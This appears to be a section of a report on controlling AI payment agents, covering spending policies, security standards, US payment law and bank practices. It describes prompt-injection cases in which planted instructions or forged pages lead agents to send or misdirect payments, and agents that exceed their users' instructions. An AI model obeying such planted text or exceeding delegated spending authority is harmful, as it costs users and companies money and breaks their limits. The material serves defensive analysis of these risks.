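In Yu and colleagues' banking test, their gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account but allowed payments to anyone in the transaction history. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but the attacker had planted an instruction to send money in parts, and the agent sent four payments of $10,000 to an existing payee. The attacker gained nothing, but the user would have had to ask for the money back. An attacker who was already a supplier, or who had taken over a supplier's account, could have kept the money.

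Amounts can go wrong in the same way. The banking policy excerpt that Suresh and Gao print requires trusted support for the recipient but not for the amount. Its "budget" of one limits a token to one transfer but does not cap the dollar amount. If a planted instruction changed $4,800 to $48,000 and left the supplier's account unchanged, these rules would allow the payment. Suresh and Gao attribute some of the attacks that still succeeded to values their policies did not check.

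Uchibeke acknowledges a similar limit to his results. On 809 of the prompts, all 14 models paid the one approved recipient. These payments were within the policy even though people who wanted to misuse the agent had written the requests, because an allowlist checks only where the money goes, not whether anyone has a good reason to send it.

Signatures don't close this gap. Suppose a forged product page convinces the agent that the company's usual boxes are no longer available, and it orders $4,800 of unsuitable ones from the approved supplier. The credential vault signs the payment correctly, and nobody alters it in transit. Chepuri and Srivastava point out about their own proofs that a valid signature shows the right person or program authorized the action, not that the action was sensible.

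Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that specific payment, not just to a known payee, though they have not tested this. An accounts-payable team can already do this by requiring a purchase order that an employee created before the invoice arrived. The four payments of $10,000 would then have failed, because nobody had ordered anything. The payment for the unsuitable boxes would also have failed if an employee had written the order, but not if the agent had written it.

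## What do rules require, and who bears the loss when a payment goes through?

The best-known security standards require systems to deny access by default, but they protect data and networks, not spending. None of them requires a company to block its own agent's payment when nobody has written a spending policy. If the agent sends $4,800 to the wrong account, US law will often treat the payment as the company's own.

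### Deny-all settings for card data

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets security requirements for organizations that handle payment cards. Under Requirement 7.3.3, the systems that control access to card data and to the computers that process it must be set to "deny all" by default. According to the accompanying guidance, companies should check this setting because some products start with "allow all".

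The standard also covers software accounts. Requirement 7.2.5, mandatory since 31 March 2025, limits application and system accounts to the privileges they need. If an AI agent has its own account on a system that handles card data, the company must limit that account in the same way.

PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a law. It covers any organization that stores, processes or transmits card data, or that could affect the data's security, but the card brands and the banks that process merchants' card payments decide who has to comply. An invoice agent that pays only by bank transfer probably falls outside the standard.

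Even where PCI DSS applies, requirement 7.3.3 controls who can access card data, not how much an agent may spend. A company could meet it while its agent has a saved card and a blank policy. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* (September 2025, according to Payment Savvy's *Payment Data and AI Tools*) suggests capping what an AI system can spend with a card number, but notes that PCI requirements don't cover such caps.

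Assessors test PCI DSS requirement 7.3.3 by examining vendor documentation and system settings. The procedure does not require them to stop the policy engine, so a system that fails open during an outage could still pass. A company therefore needs its own refusal tests even after it passes a PCI assessment.

*AI Principles* is guidance, except for the requirement that AI systems must meet whichever PCI standards apply to them. It advises against letting an AI system give management-level approvals, because software cannot accept responsibility. Ripple Custody can count an agent's own request toward a quorum, but a company that follows this advice would not allow that. The Council does accept that an AI system may take "fail-secure actions", such as isolating a computer under attack, without waiting for approval, but it warns that this power could also make denial-of-service attacks easier.

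### Failing into a state chosen in advance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards, or controls. Federal agencies must select controls from it for their systems. A private company can adopt it voluntarily, or a government contract may require it. Four of the controls apply to missing or broken components.

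| Control | What it requires | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(5), deny by default | Block network traffic unless someone has allowed it | The agent cannot reach a supplier's checkout page that nobody has approved |
| SC-7(18), fail secure | Keep the system secure when a firewall, gateway or similar device fails | A broken gateway does not let the agent's traffic through unchecked |
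| SC-24, fail in known state | Enter a chosen state when listed components fail in listed ways | The company decides beforehand what happens when the ledger goes down |
| SA-8(24), secure failure and recovery | Make sure that neither a failure nor the recovery from it breaks the security policy | A broken policy engine refuses the $4,800 |

SC-7(5) can stop an agent from using a saved company card to bypass the enforcement point, because the network blocks unapproved supplier websites. It does not block payments through connections the company has approved, such as the one to its bank.

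NIST's control SC-24 requires an organization to decide in advance what state a system will enter when it fails, but that state doesn't have to be a refusal to pay. The control leaves blanks for the state, the failures and the components, and each organization fills them in. An agency could write "refuse all payments" or "continue with payments to known suppliers, up to $200 a month".

SA-8(24) comes closest to the fail-secure principle. There, NIST says that components should fail in a state that "denies rather than grants access". Like Saltzer and Schroeder, NIST extends the principle to initialization. NIST also says that a second enforcement mechanism can keep a system secure when the first fails, but that an attacker can defeat one after the other if the two are similar. A spare copy of the same policy engine therefore helps more against a hardware fault than against an attacker who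 has found a software flaw.

Agencies rate systems as low, moderate or high impact by how much harm a failure could do, and the rating determines which controls they must apply. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* lists that control for moderate- and high-impact systems. The U.S. Department of Education's *System and Communications Protection Standards* (2025) requires SC-24 only for high-impact systems, so an agency that rated its payment agent's system as moderate might never have to decide what happens when a component fails.

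### Orders that a broker must reject

Securities law goes further by requiring checks on the transactions themselves. In the release *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that provide this access to their customers.

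These firms need controls that limit their financial exposure before an order reaches the market. The controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, that exceed set limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. Only people and accounts a firm has approved may use its trading systems.

The duty depends on the broker's access to the market, so orders that an AI agent places through such a broker must pass the same checks as a person's. The rule does not apply to the invoice agent, because it buys boxes rather than securities.

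In general, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so the customer who places the orders cannot loosen them. As an exception, according to the National Law Review, SEC staff let a broker hand specific regulatory controls to a customer by contract, but only if the customer is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. Brokers must also test the controls periodically. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes this testing as the basis for a yearly certification by the chief executive.

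The checks protect the broker and the market more than the customer. Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend at most $1,000 on a company's shares, and the agent orders $4,800 worth. If the customer's credit threshold is $50,000 and the order is a normal size, the broker has no reason under this rule to reject it, so something other than these checks has to enforce the customer's $1,000 limit.

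### What Visa requires of payment agents

Card networks bind their members by contract, and both Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on payments by agents. A law-firm summary on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, gives Visa's requirements for providers of agent payments, meaning platforms through which users place orders with AI agents. A provider must:

- register with the network;
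- verify and authenticate the user's instruction;
- enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated;
- keep records, including the details of each transaction.

The third requirement seems to rule out treating a blank policy as permission to spend without limit. If a user skips the setup, the provider has no delegation for its controls to match, so refusing payments is the natural way to comply. This is an inference from a summary, so a provider should check the rules' wording. Mastercard's terms may also differ.

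The requirements apply to platforms that serve users and don't cover a company that builds an agent to pay its own invoices by bank transfer. Compliance probably protects a platform from fines by the network, but a customer can still claim that the platform broke its contract or exceeded its authority.

### When the company's agent pays the wrong account

Suppose a forged email gives new bank details for the packaging supplier. The policy requires two finance managers to approve the $4,800 payment, but the policy engine is down and the enforcement point fails open, so the agent pays the fraudster by bank transfer.

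In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it in nearly the same form. It allocates the loss between the company and its bank roughly as follows:

1. Before any payment, the company and the bank agree on a security procedure, such as a signing key. The procedure has to be commercially reasonable.
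2. The agent's payment program sends the order with the correct key.
3. The bank follows the procedure in good faith and sends the money.
4. The order binds the company, generally even if nobody authorized it.

The two-manager rule is not one of these steps because it is part of the company's internal policy, and the bank checks only what it agreed to check. A log showing that the engine was down, or that it recorded a refusal in observation-only mode, explains the mistake but does not oblige the bank to return the money.

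Article 4A gives the company two ways to shift the loss to the bank. One is to prove that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got access or information through the company. This will usually be hard, because the company gave the agent its task and its access to the key. The test refers to a "person", so a court might have to decide how it applies to software, but the order could still be traced to the employees who set up the agent and its credentials.

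The other way is for the customer to restrict in writing, beforehand, which payment orders the bank may accept in its name. If the bank had agreed to accept nothing over $1,000 from the agent's credential without a second approval, and then paid the $4,800 anyway, the company would have a much stronger claim. The company should therefore give its most important limits to the bank as well as to the policy engine. The bank can also still apply those limits when the engine is down.

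Without such a restriction, the company can try to recover the $4,800 from the fraudster, or from the vendor of the enforcement point if their contract allows it, but neither route is reliable. For most bank transfers, L in the break-even rule (the money the company could not recover) should therefore be close to the full payment.

### When a consumer's agent overspends

Consumers have more protection than companies, but less than they might expect when an agent they chose to use makes the payment. Suppose a consumer tells a shopping agent to spend up to $50 on headphones, and it buys a $400 pair.

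If the agent paid from a bank account or with a debit card, Regulation E applies. According to the Mondaq summary, the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent exceeded what the consumer intended. The $400 payment therefore counts as authorized. The presumption ends once the consumer notifies the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Deleting the agent's app or lowering its limit does not necessarily notify the bank, so a consumer who wants to cut off an agent should also tell the bank.

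If the agent used a credit card, Regulation Z applies. A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the consumer's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the agent has permission. According to the summary, this standard "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the $400 charge is probably authorized as well.

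Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed. The card issuer must investigate and may have to credit the account, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. Here the merchant delivered the headphones the agent ordered, so an honest dispute would be weak. According to the summary, some consumers will nevertheless describe an agent's poor choice as a failed delivery. Merchants with many disputes risk penalties or the loss of their card processing, and only large merchants are likely to have the bargaining power to pass the risk to the agent platform by contract.

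A $50 limit at the enforcement point would have prevented the dispute over whether the consumer authorized the purchase. The system can refuse a payment over the limit without proof of what the consumer meant, and no money moves. After the purchase, the consumer has to show that a payment made with valid credentials was not authorized, and the law mostly presumes that it was.

A hijacked agent is a harder case than a stolen card number, which the thief plainly has no authority to use. When hidden text on a web page redirects an agent, the attacker may never see the card number, and the payment comes from an agent the consumer did authorize. A court could treat this as theft or as an agent exceeding its instructions. US payment law does not specifically address agents, so neither consumers nor banks should assume they know how a court would rule.

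### Who pays for an agent's bad judgment

Banks and their customers have a fairly clear starting point for deciding who bears a loss. The statutes leave gaps for disputes between a user and the company that provides the agent, and courts have to fill them with general legal principles. The result in these disputes depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

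Some disputes concern conditions that nobody wrote down. The Mondaq summary describes an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits, but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags again. The user can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent that books a family vacation within a $5,000 budget, but chooses nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Every payment was authorized, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

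Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow and founder of the company Integria AI, lists five parties that might bear such a loss: the user, the model provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment provider. She argues that no rule today determines which of them is responsible, and proposes deciding in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. When card networks introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave everyone a reason to upgrade.

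When a customer has not written a policy, Wagman's test would weigh against a platform that lets a new agent spend without limits. The platform could easily make refusal the default, which would protect every customer who forgets to write one. But the customer could also have easily prevented the loss by writing the policy, so the test would not always favor the customer. A platform that warned about the blank policy and required someone to confirm it would have a better defense than one that did neither.

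Better records make these disputes easier to resolve but cannot prevent them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman points out that a signature proves what the user authorized, but not that the agent interpreted it correctly. The Mondaq summary recommends recording what the user reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, rather than relying on a checkbox or voice prompt alone. It also recommends that when a user withdraws an agent's authority, the change take effect before the next transaction.

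Asking the user to approve every purchase avoids much of the problem. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, works this way. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Her argument is stronger for a $6 purchase than for a nonrefundable flight. A provider could drop approval for small, reversible purchases and keep it for the rest.

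### Banks that refuse outside agents

A bank can reject a company's agent even if the company has done everything right. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let unauthorized outside agents read account information but stop them from moving customers' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks a double-digit number of agent logins each week.

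The report appeared on a small trade site and names only one bank executive, Wurster, so the details of the other three banks' policies are uncertain. Schwab's figure is small for a large brokerage and counts only the attempts Schwab detected. It may miss agents that sign in with a customer's password and behave like a person.

A bank that blocks agents is applying default deny, because it cannot see an agent's policy or tell whether one exists. It sees only a login, which could belong to a careful accounts-payable agent or to one that a fraudster controls. The law would often leave the customer with the loss, but the bank would still have to handle the complaints and investigations.

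Blocking agents also takes a choice away from customers. A customer who has knowingly authorized an agent and accepted the risk is refused just as a thief would be. A bank that blocks other companies' agents could later offer its own and leave its customers with no alternative. Customers who rely on an agent, perhaps because they find banking websites hard to use, lose the most. Some will try to disguise the agent as themselves, which makes it harder for the bank to tell who is paying.

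This objection is strongest against a permanent ban on all agents. It is weaker against refusing agents that cannot yet prove their authority, provided they have some way to prove it. Cross describes two possible ways. FIS, a payments processor, argued in October 2026 for virtual cards made for agents, with spending limits, lists of permitted merchants and automatic expiry. Walmart announced Agent Profiles, a feature that lets customers cap what an agent spends or require approval before it buys. Both let customers use an agent while keeping the limits on it outside the agent itself.

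Before onboarding an agent, the company in the invoice example should ask its bank which connections the agent may use. If the bank allows only read access, the agent can still match invoices to past payments and prepare new payments for a finance manager to send. The company should not give the agent a manager's password to get around the block, because the bank's records would show the manager making the payments, and under Article 4A the company would probably bear the loss if one went wrong.

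### What supervisors expect

Supervisors have begun to apply firms' existing duties to their use of AI agents. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that a firm keeps all its legal obligations when it delegates work to AI. They report that US regulators, including FINRA and the federal banking agencies, increasingly expect firms to address unauthorized actions by agents and inadequate supervision of those agents.

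The lawyers advise separating access from authority. An invoice agent may have access to the bank connection because it needs to pay listed suppliers, but that does not give it authority to pay a new one. They recommend backing written instructions with technical controls, such as permissions and approval gates, and testing whether the agent waits for human approval and resists attempts to expand its authority. The law firm's recommendations are not requirements, but a company that had followed them would find it easier to defend itself after a bad payment.

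Singapore has been more specific about governance. According to Cross, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later. Banks that run payment agents will need to list them in an inventory, assess their risks and show that the board oversees them. A bank could use the inventory to find an agent that someone launched without finishing its setup. It would still have to decide and test whether an agent's payments stop when the policy is missing.

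US Senators Hawley and Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Cross, the bill would extend liability for computer crime to operators and developers whose agents cause damage by hacking. It could matter to a company whose agent breaks into another system to finish a task, but it would not settle who pays when an agent with valid credentials sends $4,800 to the wrong supplier.
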